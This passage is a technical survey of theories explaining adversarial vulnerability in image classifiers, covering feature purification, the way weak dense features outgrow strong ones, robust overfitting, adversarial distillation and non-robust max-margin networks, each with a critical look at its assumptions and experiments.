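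The specialised neuron still receives a small push along Mw*. Consider what one active input contributes to the update. By the earlier formula for gradient descent, the contribution is g·y·x, with g always positive. Its inner product with Mw* is

g·y·⟨Mw*, x⟩ = g·y·⟨w*, z⟩ = g·|⟨w*, z⟩|.

The last step holds because y is defined as the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩. The result is never negative, so every active input pushes the neuron towards Mw*, whichever feature the neuron has learned. Random noise largely averages out over many inputs.

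A short calculation gives the size of the push. Let c be the average of y·w*ⱼ·zⱼ over all inputs, a measure of how well a single feature predicts the label. It is about the same for every feature. A neuron that has specialised in Mⱼ is active whenever Mⱼ is present, so it receives the full amount c along its own feature. Another feature Mₗ predicts the label equally well, but the neuron can learn from it only while it is active, which is on a fraction k/d of inputs. Along Mₗ it therefore receives about c·k/d. After many steps, the weights have the form

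wᵣ ≈ Θ(1)·Mⱼ + the sum over all other features l of Θ(k/d)·Mₗ.

Θ(k/d) means "k/d times some constant factor", and each term in the sum has the sign of the corresponding entry of w*. The full proof is much harder than this calculation because it has to control the noise, the changing factor g and the neurons that don't start out clearly more aligned with one feature than with the others. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same formula to describe what a network has learned before adversarial training. It mistakenly describes k as the number of image categories. In the sparse coding model, k is the number of features present in a typical input.

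Clean training never removes the mixture because, on unaltered inputs, ⟨Mw*, x⟩ has the same sign as the label, so the mixture shifts the output slightly in the correct direction. The loss does not penalise errors that would appear only under a perturbation. More data would not remove the mixture either, since it comes from the true relation between features and label, which is present in any large sample.

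The direction Mw* also fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature. In the worked example, its score has variance 1 and its usefulness is about 0.8, which an attacker with a radius of 0.083 can lower to about −82. As they argued, it is a real pattern in the data, but it consists of tiny amounts of the same features that the robust rule uses.

In this model, training can learn brittle features without preferring them. Gradient descent strengthens whatever predicts the label on the inputs where a neuron is active. It learns the robust feature quickly and the brittle direction slowly, and a loss based only on accuracy does not stop it from learning the brittle direction.

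### Why a small mixture has a large effect under attack

In the worked example, k/d is about 0.00014, so a neuron contains roughly one part of its own feature and 0.00014 parts of each of the 999,999 others. Together, these small parts add up to a vector of length (k/d)·√d = 0.14, about a seventh as long as the part from the neuron's own feature.

When a clean input contains the neuron's own feature, the main part of the neuron responds at 0.083. The mixture responds at about 0.00014, because it overlaps with only the 145 features that are present and their contributions have random signs. A dense perturbation moves every feature slightly in the direction given by w*, so it lines up with the whole mixture.

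| Part of the neuron | Response to a clean input that contains its feature | Response to a dense perturbation of length 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| Main feature | 0.083 | 0.00008 |
| Dense mixture | 0.00014 | 0.012 |

The mixture responds about 83 times more strongly to the perturbation than to the clean input. This ratio is √(d/k), so it grows with more features or sparser inputs.

One neuron's change of 0.012 is still small next to its normal response of 0.083, but the mixture points the same way in every neuron, so the changes add up. On clean inputs, the main responses of the 145 active neurons partly cancel, because some favour one label and some the other, and their total is about 1. The dense perturbation changes that total by 145 × 0.012 ≈ 1.7. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, this flips the predicted label for about nine inputs in ten. In a network without mixtures,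 the same perturbation would change the output by only 0.012 and flip the label for about one input in a hundred.

Because of the mixtures, a perturbation of length about √d/k², which is 0.048 in the example, is therefore enough to flip the network's classification of a typical input. A network without mixtures can withstand perturbations up to a length of about 1/√k, or 0.083.

That gap is narrow at realistic sizes. Its two ends differ by a factor of k^1.5/√d, which is 1.7 in the example. The factor exceeds 1 only if k is larger than the cube root of d, which matches the lower end of the range in which Allen-Zhu and Li prove the gap, from k = d^0.3334 to k = d^0.3999. Even at the upper end, the factor is only about d^0.1, which is roughly 4 when d is a million and 10 when d is ten billion. By comparison, a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 numbers. The constants and logarithms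 left out here could easily outweigh a factor this small, so the theorem shows that the mechanism works in the limit of very large d but does not predict how fragile a real image classifier will be.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem shows that, under standard training, the network's clean accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, while its robust accuracy at a suitable ℓ2 radius approaches zero. This holds even with unlimited training data, so brittleness on these data is not a form of overfitting to a small sample.

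In the second theorem, adversarial training starts from the clean-trained network and brings robust accuracy close to 100% at the same radius, while changing each neuron only slightly. Even when the training attack is as simple as the single-step fast gradient method, the resulting network withstands every perturbation within the radius, which is a stronger guarantee than experiments can provide.

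The earlier calculation also explains how adversarial training removes the mixture. While the mixtures are present, the attack moves an input mainly along Mw*, against its label. A perturbation of length 0.083 changes ⟨Mw*, x⟩ by 0.083 × 1,000 = 83. The altered input therefore contributes

g·y·⟨Mw*, x + δ⟩ ≈ g·(1 − 83) = −82g

along Mw*, where the clean input would contribute about g. The push has changed direction and become much stronger, so training now shrinks the mixture. The main feature survives because the dense attack changes its amount by only 0.00008, compared with the 0.083 that is normally present. As the mixture disappears, the attack has less to gain from Mw*, and the push against it fades.

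In the example, removing the whole mixture would turn a neuron's weight vector by about 8 degrees and shorten it by about 1%. A brittle network can thus become robust while each neuron's weight vector keeps nearly the same direction. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* concludes from this that if clean training already learns most of each robust feature, what it has learned can be useful to adversarial training.

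The third result is a lower bound on the robust error of simpler models. No linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or neural tangent kernel of this network can be robust here, whatever algorithm trains it. A low-degree polynomial is a sum of products that each involve only a few input coordinates. For the kernel, the theorem shows that the robust error under perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm is about one half, no better than guessing between the two labels.

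Intuitively, a robust rule has to ignore tiny amounts of a feature and respond to large ones, separately for each of the million features. A linear model cannot do this because its response is proportional to the amount. In the kernel regime, each neuron stays close to its random starting direction, which overlaps with every feature by only about 1/√d, or 0.001, so hardly any neuron can single out one feature and apply a threshold to it. Robustness on these data therefore requires the hidden weights to move, although under standard training the same movement adds the mixtures.

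Microsoft Research relates these results to an older disagreement about complexity in large networks. Some researchers think complexity harms robustness, because a very flexible model may fit the data in an overcomplicated way that leaves an error close to every input. Others think only a complex model can be robust. The theorems support the second view for sparse coding data, provided the complex model undergoes adversarial training, but they do not rule out the first view for other data.

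### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

The direction Mw* depends only on the features and the labelling rule, so it is the same for every random start. Two networks trained separately on the same task will differ in which neurons specialise in which features, but their mixtures will point the same way, so a perturbation along −Mw* lowers the output of both. The same argument applies if the networks are trained on different examples from the same distribution. Szegedy and colleagues observed this kind of transfer between networks in 2013.

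Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar explanation, attributing transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. Allen-Zhu and Li add that networks would share these features because the mixture is close to an average over the labelled data, and independent samples from one distribution have nearly the same average.

Taken literally, the model predicts that a single direction should fool every network on every input of a class, but most of the perturbations in the main test of Szegedy and colleagues did not transfer. One likely reason is that real attacks also use details of a particular network and a particular image. The weak transfer from ResNets to vision transformers suggests that architecture matters too, and the theorems cover only one architecture.

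The account fits the strong transfer between adversarially trained networks somewhat better. Purified networks no longer share a mixture, but they still share the main features. An attacker with a large enough perturbation radius could alter those features directly and fool many such networks at once. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this, but it agrees with the results of Awad and colleagues.

### Measurements on AlexNet and ResNet-34

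The matrix M is unknown for photographs, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for indirect signs of the predicted form in the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10.

They first trained on clean images and then continued with adversarial training, which let them compare the same neuron before and after. After clean training, the ResNet-34 had a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was above 65% and robust accuracy above 42%. The theorem does not predict this loss of roughly 15 points in clean accuracy, since it says the purified network stays almost perfectly accurate on sparse coding data. The difference must come from something in real photographs or in the training of deep networks.

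They then measured how strongly each neuron's weights correlated between stages of training. The weights after clean training had little correlation with the random start, which confirms that the networks were learning features and had left the lazy regime. The weights after adversarial training correlated much more strongly with those after clean training, as purification predicts. The correlation should have been low if adversarial training had replaced the brittle features with entirely different ones.

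However, the design of the experiment makes this result easier to obtain. When Allen-Zhu and Li studied the later layers of the ResNet-34, they kept the earlier layers fixed at the weights of an adversarially trained network. The later layers therefore received inputs that were already fairly robust, which may have left them with less to change. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the last stage of training early, which limits how far the weights can move. A high correlation under these conditions shows that a small change in a layer can greatly improve robustness, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a whole network trains freely until it converges.

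Even with robust early layers frozen in place, clean training of the later layers still produced a network with 0% robust accuracy. Brittleness can evidently arise in the later layers alone, as one would expect if every layer trained on clean data accumulates its own mixtures of features.

The third kind of evidence is how the perturbations look. Perturbations made against the clean-trained networks look like random noise spread over the whole picture, and they are dense, meaning they involve very many features at once. Those made against adversarially trained networks look more like parts of objects. Microsoft Research describes the first kind as attacks on dense mixtures and the second as attacks on "pure signals". Adversarial training changed pictures of individual neurons in a similar way. One that had shown a horse blended with other patterns showed a cleaner horse afterwards.

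These pictures are consistent with the theory but cannot establish it, because many other explanations also predict noisy perturbations for standard networks. The measured density is more specific evidence because it rules out attacks that target only one or two unusual features. But it does not show that the perturbation follows the average direction Mw*, which is the theory's distinctive claim. A more direct test would estimate Mw* from the data and measure how much of a typical perturbation lies along it.

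### How much depends on the assumptions

The scheduled threshold matters most because it determines how large the mixture becomes. In the calculation above, the mixture's coefficient equals the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. That fraction is k/d only because the threshold keeps the neuron inactive whenever its own feature is absent. If a lower threshold let the neuron activate on a tenth of all inputs, the coefficient would be closer to 0.1, and the mixture would overwhelm the main feature. Real networks learn their biases by gradient descent, and the proof does not show whether they would reach a similar level of sparsity without a scheduled threshold.

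The fixed output weights seem less important. Training them could make some neurons count more than others, but this would not cancel the mixture, because it points the same way in all of the specialised neurons. Still, the theorems do not cover training both layers together, and the two could interact in ways this argument misses.

The second theorem covers adversarial training that starts from a clean-trained network. Practitioners usually start from random weights instead, so there are no clean-trained neurons to purify. Such a network might never form the mixtures, form and remove them continually, or learn different features altogether. The statement that each neuron changes only a little has no meaning in that case. Allen-Zhu and Li present purification as one goal of adversarial training, and other researchers describe the training's main effect differently.

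The restriction to two layers is harder to assess. In a deep network, later layers' features are combinations built by earlier layers, and an attacker can change them only through those layers. Microsoft Research reports that the researchers hope to extend the theory to layer-by-layer purification and that they consider the findings "still very provisional". Natural images have much more structure than sparsity, so the mixtures in real networks might have other properties besides being dense.

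The data model has been useful for other problems, including the study of contrastive learning, a way of training without labels. But it assumes that all features are about equally strong, common and informative. In photographs, some features are large and obvious, such as the outline of an animal, and others are so faint that they predict the label only in combination. The sparse coding theorems explain how a neuron that has learned a robust feature can also become brittle, but they do not cover cases where a few strong features compete with many faint ones and a neuron might mainly learn the faint ones.

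## How many weak signals outgrow a few strong ones in training

In the sparse coding account, a neuron learns one robust feature well and also picks up a faint mixture of the others. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) describes a setting in which standard training hardly learns the robust feature. In this setting, each class has a strong, robust feature that appears in a few places in a picture and a weak feature that appears in many. The weak feature gives training a small push from every place it appears, and together these pushes can outweigh the large push from the strong feature. Adversarial training starts the same way, but then the weak feature stops growing and the strong one overtakes it.

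### Pictures made of patches

An input X consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers, much as one might cut a photograph into small squares. Each of the k classes has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust feature vector v. All these vectors have length 1, lie at right angles to each other and point along coordinate axes. In an input with label y, every patch has one of two forms:

robust-feature patch: x_p = α_p·u_y + ξ_p

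non-robust-feature patch: x_p = β_p·v_y + ξ_p

The positive numbers α_p and β_p give the strength of the feature, and ξ_p is random noise. In a picture of a cat, the ears might fill a few patches of the first form, while a faint fur texture runs through many patches of the second. Li and Li assume two things about the strengths:

- Every α_p is much larger than every β_p.
- For some power τ of at least 3, the sum of α_p^τ over the robust-feature patches is much smaller than the sum of β_p^τ over the non-robust-feature patches.

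The second assumption, the density condition, requires the weak feature to appear in enough patches to outweigh the strong one even after the strengths are raised to a power, which favours large values.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ radius ε that is larger than β but much smaller than α. Because the features lie along coordinate axes, the attacker can change the amount of every feature in every patch by up to ε at once. This can erase the weak feature everywhere but only reduce the strong one.

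The network has one hidden layer and is convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same weights to every patch. Class i has m neurons of its own, and its score is

F_i(X) = the sum over its neurons r and all patches p of S(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩).

The class with the highest score is the network's answer. S is a smoothed version of the ReLU:

S(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0,

S(z) = z^q / (q·ϱ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and ϱ,

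S(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)·ϱ for z ≥ ϱ.

Between 0 and ϱ the output curves upwards, and above ϱ it rises linearly. Li and Li mostly use q = 3, so in the curved part doubling the response multiplies the output by eight. Training starts from small random weights and changes only the hidden layer.

### Two solutions that fit the data

Suppose each class has a single neuron with weights γ·v_i, where γ is large. The correct class then gets a score of about γβ from every weak patch and the other classes get almost nothing, so the training loss is close to zero. An attacker can subtract the weak feature from each of these patches and add ε of another class's weak feature, and the network will then almost always give the wrong answer.

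With weights γ·u_i instead, the training loss is also close to zero, but the attacker can only reduce α to α − ε. Li and Li prove that the standard loss has a global minimum with robust error near 100% and another with robust error near zero. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate here without the weak features, and its robustness depends on which solution gradient descent reaches.

### The race between the two features

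During training, the weights of a neuron for class i stay close to the form

w ≈ A·u_i + B·v_i,

plus small amounts of noise and of other classes' features. Each patch of a class-i input pushes the neuron towards itself, and the push is proportional to the slope S′ at the neuron's current response. A strong patch produces a response of αA and contains an amount α of the feature u_i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

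A ← A + (η/k) · average of [ (1 − p_i) · sum of S′(α_p·A)·α_p over the robust-feature patches ],

B ← B + (η/k) · average of [ (1 − p_i) · sum of S′(β_p·B)·β_p over the non-robust-feature patches ].

Here p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and the average runs over inputs of class i. The factor 1 − p_i is the same in both lines, so it affects how fast the signals grow but not which outgrows the other.

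At the start the weights are small and the responses lie on the curved part of S, where the slope is (z/ϱ)^(q−1). Substituting this and writing c for the common factors gives

A ← A + c·A^(q−1) · Σα^q,

B ← B + c·B^(q−1) · Σβ^q.

The strength of a patch is raised to the power q because the slope contributes q − 1 factors of it and the patch itself contributes one more. If A and B start at about the same size, the feature with the larger sum of these powers outgrows the other.

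Li and Li simulated this with two classes and 16 patches per input. One patch had α = 2, the other fifteen had β = 1, and q was 3. The sums are

strong feature: 1 × 2³ = 8,

weak feature: 15 × 1³ = 15,

so the weak feature grows faster. Its lead also compounds, because with q = 3 the growth of each coefficient is proportional to its own square. The simulation has 100 neurons per class and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the neuron that is best aligned with a given feature starts with an overlap of about 0.025. If one treats the steps as continuous, the best overlap with the weak feature grows about fortyfold before it reaches 1, where the curved part of S ends. In that time the best overlap with the strong feature only about doubles. With an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant, both would grow at steady rates and the strong feature would keep a fixed share of the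 weights.

A lucky random start could still let the strong feature win, but for q = 3 it would need a head start of 15/8, or nearly twofold. With 100 neurons competing for each feature, fewer than one random start in a hundred would give it that much.

Once the weak feature reaches the straight part of S, the network soon becomes confident on its training data. The factor 1 − p_i falls towards zero and all growth slows, which leaves the strong feature close to its starting value. The main theorem on standard training states that, for large d and after enough steps, the network

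- classifies every training input correctly,
- has clean accuracy near 100%, even on inputs from which one has deleted the strong feature,
- and has robust accuracy near zero.

The perturbation used to prove the last point replaces the weak feature with the weak feature of another class, chosen at random. It depends on the features and not on the trained weights, so the same perturbation fools every network that ends up in this state. This is another possible explanation for why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, and it is close to the one Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

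### How much depends on the density condition

Which feature grows faster depends on the feature strengths and the activation function. If α rises from 2 to 2.47, its cube exceeds 15 and the strong feature grows faster. At α = 3, the sums are 27 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one, although the weak feature still appears in fifteen times as many patches. Changing the activation function to q = 4 while keeping the original strengths gives sums of 16 and 15, so the strong feature grows slightly faster.

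For q = 3, one strong patch balances (α/β)³ weak ones. That means 8 weak patches if the strong feature is twice as strong, and 1,000 if it is ten times as strong. A CIFAR-10 picture cut into 4 × 4-pixel squares has only 64 patches. If one held the strong feature and the other 63 held the weak one, the weak feature would outgrow the strong one only if the strong one were less than about four times as strong.

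The argument therefore depends heavily on the density condition. Li and Li reasonably chose it to match earlier evidence that photographs contain faint but widespread patterns, but they did not measure the two sums in photographs. Their detailed assumptions also treat P, α and β as constants, so "much larger" can only mean larger by some fixed factor, and the theorem does not give a value for that factor. It shows that weak features can outgrow strong ones, but not how often real data meet the condition.

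### Two phases of adversarial training

For adversarial training, Li and Li use a one-step attack. It moves the input in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, with a step proportional to the gradient, and then clips the change to the radius ε. If a is the fraction of the strong feature that this removes and b the fraction of the weak one, the early growth becomes

A ← A + c·A^(q−1) · Σα^q·(1 − a)^q, with a = min( ε/α, about η̃·ΣA^q ),

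B ← B + c·B^(q−1) · Σβ^q·(1 − b)^q, with b = min( ε/β, about η̃·ΣB^q ).

The sums of A^q and B^q run over the neurons of the class, and η̃ is the step size of the attack.

At first the network barely responds to anything, so the gradient is tiny and the attack removes almost nothing. The weak feature grows as it does in standard training. When ΣB^q reaches about 1/η̃, the attack is strong enough to erase the weak feature from the training inputs, and B stops growing. The attack can remove at most ε/α of the strong feature, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B.

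In the simulation, ε was 1.2, enough to erase the weak feature but at most 60% of the strong one. By the formula above, a full-strength attack slows the strong feature to 0.4³, or about 6%, of its normal growth and stops the weak one from growing. The switch came near epoch 150 of 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Before the switch, the network had perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, which began to rise afterwards.

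The main theorem on adversarial training states that the network eventually classifies every training input correctly under every allowed perturbation, learns the robust features, and reaches robust accuracy near 100% on new data. This theorem covers training from random weights, whereas the feature purification theorem starts from a network already trained in the standard way.

The early phase depends partly on the choice of attack. The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they move the input by a full step even when the gradient is tiny. In the simulated data, a sign attack with radius 1.2 would push the weak feature from 1 to −0.2 from the first step, and B would hardly grow. The model's prediction that adversarial training begins by learning non-robust features may therefore not hold for the attacks people normally use.

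One-step training also has a known failure that the theorem does not reproduce. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method. Within one epoch, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. By saving the weights more often, Pan found that the direction of the one-step attack lost all alignment with the PGD direction during the collapse. This cannot happen in Li and Li's model, because one gradient step keeps finding the feature that the network relies on.

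### A perturbation made of strong features

The claim of near-perfect robustness has a more serious problem. An attacker facing a network built on strong features can weaken the correct feature and also add an amount ε of another class's strong feature to every patch. The network sums its responses over all patches, so for large weights the wrong class gets a score proportional to P·ε, while the correct class keeps only α − ε from each strong patch. With the simulation's numbers, these values are 16 × 1.2 = 19.2 and 0.8.

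Li and Li avoid this in their proof of the robust minimum by treating P as a constant that α easily outweighs. But the density condition requires the weak patches to outnumber the strong ones by more than (α/β)^q. Since ε is larger than β, the faint copies then always add up to more than what remains of the correct feature, at least if all patches of one kind are equally strong and the network treats the classes alike. The condition that makes weak features outgrow strong ones in standard training thus seems to rule out full robustness for this network after adversarial training. A threshold in each neuron, like the one in the sparse coding model, could solve the problem by filtering out the faint copies.

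A threshold would not fix the simulation, because its perturbation radius is too large for any classifier to be robust. Two inputs from different classes differ by at most about 2 in any coordinate, so an attacker who can move each input by up to 1.2 per coordinate can make them identical. No classifier can then have a true robust accuracy much above 50%. The growth equations do not depend on any of this, and they still explain why adversarial training would shift a network from weak features towards strong ones. The theorem's guarantee against every perturbation is much less certain.

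### Tests on real images

Nobody can measure A and B directly in a network trained on photographs, so Li and Li rebuilt images from a network's activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They used a reference network with standard training for the images with non-robust features and an adversarially trained one for the images with robust features. They then trained new networks and tested them on both sets of images.

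The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The ℓ∞ radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two. The last two columns show accuracy on the rebuilt images.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-robust features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
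| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

The differences all go in the predicted direction but are less extreme than in the theorem. Standard training on CIFAR-10 still gave 61% accuracy on the robust-feature images, so the network had learned a good deal from robust features. Adversarial training raised that figure by less than 7 points and lowered accuracy on the non-robust-feature images by 81 points. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems to work mainly by suppressing non-robust features.

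The measurement is also somewhat circular. A standard network might do well on images built from another standard network because the two process images in similar ways, whatever mix of features the images contain.

In a second experiment, Li and Li changed a CIFAR-10 image within a radius of 8/255 so that its activations in a reference network resembled those of an image from a target class, then showed the result to a separately trained network. Against a standard network, perturbations made with the standard reference produced the target label in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes, while those made with the adversarially trained reference did so in only 1% to 11%. Against an adversarially trained network, the order reversed in the dog-to-cat test, where the standard reference succeeded in 15% of cases and the adversarially trained one in 26%. This fits the idea that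 each kind of network is most vulnerable through the features it has learned, though most attacks on the adversarially trained network failed with either reference.

### Robust overfitting

After adversarial training on photographs, a network usually resists nearly every attack on its training images but far fewer on test images. Its robust test accuracy often peaks partway through training and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it is puzzling because accuracy on unperturbed test images stays high. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, attributes robust overfitting to memorisation.

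They first show that one classifier can be accurate on new clean data and robust on the training data, but brittle under perturbations of new data. They start with an accurate but brittle classifier and override it within the perturbation radius of each training input, so that it always gives that input's label there. For N training inputs with D numbers each, the override needs about N·D extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new data needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D. Memorising the training data can therefore lower the adversarial training loss with far fewer parameters than learning to be robust on new data.

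They then follow the weights on patch data with one signal patch per input and random noise in the others. Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns part of the signal, enough to classify clean inputs.
2. The signal stops growing, because the attack removes almost all of it from the training inputs.
3. The network fits the noise in each training input, which it can use to recognise that input even under attack.

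At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network correctly classified 98.5% of new clean inputs and 17.5% of attacked ones. The simulated attack was strong enough to erase the entire signal, so no classifier could have done well on the attacked inputs. In addition, the attack used in training could alter only the signal patch, so it left intact the noise that the network was memorising.

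The later theorem by the same researchers predicts near-perfect robust accuracy from adversarial training. The two results differ mainly in how much of the strong signal remains after the attack. In the 2024 model, a fixed fraction always remains, so the strong feature can keep growing. In the 2023 model, the radius is only slightly smaller than the signal, so the attack leaves almost nothing to learn from except noise. Real datasets may well contain images of both kinds.

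Besides memorised noise, a change in the features a network relies on could cause robust accuracy to fall later in adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that networks learn more features shared by several classes until robust accuracy peaks, then come to rely more on features specific to one class. They use the same pattern to explain why it helps to train with soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes.

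### Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

In adversarial distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the soft labels of a robust "teacher" on perturbed inputs. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can give poor results. The usual explanation is that the student has too little capacity to imitate the teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a mechanism for this based on the memorisation model.

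They first looked for training images that a given architecture never learns to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and checked each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 small MobileNet-V2 networks failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The ResNet-18 networks all failed on 5,217, and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 networks on 1,559. Since larger networks learn many of these images, bad labels or corrupted pictures cannot account for most of them.

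In the theoretical model, some training inputs contain a robust feature that the student can learn and a few contain one that it cannot. The teacher's behaviour on the second group decides the outcome. For an input with label +1, if the teacher gives that label probability p and the student's output is f, the gradient of the loss with respect to f is

σ(f) − p, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)).

A student that cannot detect the feature has an output near 0, so σ(f) is about 0.5. If the teacher's probability p is also 0.5, the gradient vanishes. If the teacher is confident, p is close to 1 and the gradient stays near −0.5. Training then steadily pushes the student's output up, and the student can only fit the noise because it cannot detect the useful feature.

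Lee and Chung prove that the student's robust test error is near zero with the uncertain teacher and at least about one half with the confident one. The confident teacher may itself be more robust than the uncertain one, because it can use a feature that the student lacks. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way as the confident teacher because its labels are always certain, but it succeeds when the data contain no unlearnable inputs.

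In a test on real images, they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell for ordinary adversarial training and for a student with a confident teacher, but stayed stable for a student with an uncertain teacher. They also compared two public teachers across five distillation methods. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a completely certain prediction and about 2.3 for an even spread over ten classes.

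| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's final robust accuracy | Drop from the student's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The student's figures are averages over the five methods, and its final robust accuracy is its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two teachers differ in more than their entropy, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. But across a wider set of public models, teachers with higher entropy on these images also tended to produce more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust students.

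The experiments support the practical advice to choose a teacher that makes low-confidence predictions where the student performs poorly, but they are less conclusive about the mechanism. The proof fixes the student's weights for one feature at zero so that the student cannot detect it, whereas a small real network has to divide its capacity between features and may learn some of them partially. As in the 2023 model, the training attack can change only the signal patch.

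### Orthogonal features and two layers

All of these theorems assume that the features are orthogonal, so an attack on the weak feature leaves the strong one unchanged, and the weights split cleanly into A and B. If robust features in photographs are partly made of non-robust ones, as Crawford and colleagues suspect, learning one would also strengthen the other, and neither would clearly outgrow the other.

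The networks also have only one hidden layer, and the patches stay the same throughout training. In a deep network, the later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, which change during training. A pattern that is faint in the pixels could become strong after a few layers, and one that fills many patches could end up in a single number. The comparison of Σα^q with Σβ^q might then give a different result at each layer. Li and Li name deep networks and multi-step attacks as the next cases to study.

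The 2024 model also gives each class exactly one strong feature and one weak one. Real classes are more varied. For example, cars seen from the front and from the side share a label but few visible parts. The growth equations do not cover a neuron that is pushed equally by several such features at once.

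## How training averages the features that share a label

A network can recognise cars from both the front and the side by learning a separate detector for each view, or by adding the two views together in a single detector. Both networks label ordinary pictures of cars correctly, but the second is easier to fool. Several theorems show that standard training leads to the second kind of solution, even when a robust network exists that fits the data equally well.

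### What happens after every training example is correct

The first theorems concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases by a positive number α multiplies the output by α² without changing any predicted label, so only the direction of θ, the vector of all weights and biases, affects the predictions.

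To find out which direction training settles on, theorists study the max-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The product yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is the margin of example i. It is positive if the label is correct, and larger if the network is more confident. The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. Roughly, no tiny change of the weights can shrink them without breaking a constraint. A KKT point need not be the best solution, or even the best in its neighbourhood. For a two-layer network, the conditions mean that each hidden weight vector has the form

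wⱼ = vⱼ × the sum of λᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ over the examples i on which neuron j is active,

where vⱼ is the neuron's output weight. The numbers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless example i has a margin of exactly 1.

Gradient flow tends to such a point because the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Under the exponential loss, an example with margin 10 gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight in the gradient as one with margin 20. Over time, the network's weights become almost entirely a sum of contributions from the smallest-margin examples, which is the form given above. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once gradient flow has classified every training example correctly, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point.

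### A large margin without robustness

For a linear classifier with weights of a fixed size, a larger margin means a greater distance from the decision boundary. This need not hold for networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that KKT points can be very brittle.

They illustrate this with d training inputs in d dimensions. Input xⱼ has the value √d in coordinate j and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs have the label +1. Two networks with one neuron per input both fit these data:

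- network A sums yⱼ·ReLU(2⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d − 1),
- network B sums yⱼ·ReLU(⟨xⱼ, x⟩/d).

Both networks give every example a margin of exactly 1. Network B does so with smaller weights and no biases, so it is better by the max-margin criterion. With d = 10,000, a change shorter than 50 cannot switch on any other neuron or flip the label in network A. In network B, every other neuron sits exactly at its threshold, so a tiny change can activate it. An attacker can take an input with label +1 and add 0.0004 times each of the 5,000 inputs with label −1. The neuron for each of those 5,000 inputs then contributes −0.0004, so a perturbation of length 2.8 lowers the output from 1 to −1. The thresholds that protect network A make its weights and biases larger, which the max-margin problem penalises.

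The general theorem covers m nearly orthogonal training inputs of length √d. A network exists that withstands perturbations of order √d on all of them. But at every KKT point, whatever the network's width, a single perturbation along the sum of yᵢ·xᵢ, with length of order √(d/m), changes the predicted label of every training example. The attacker subtracts it from the positive inputs and adds it to the negative ones.

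The proof requires fewer training examples than dimensions, but the same direction also worked in experiments with up to d^1.5 examples in d dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had margins close to the smallest, and one small perturbation flipped the network's prediction on all of these. Results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000. The labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn that would generalise. The theorem also covers only training inputs.

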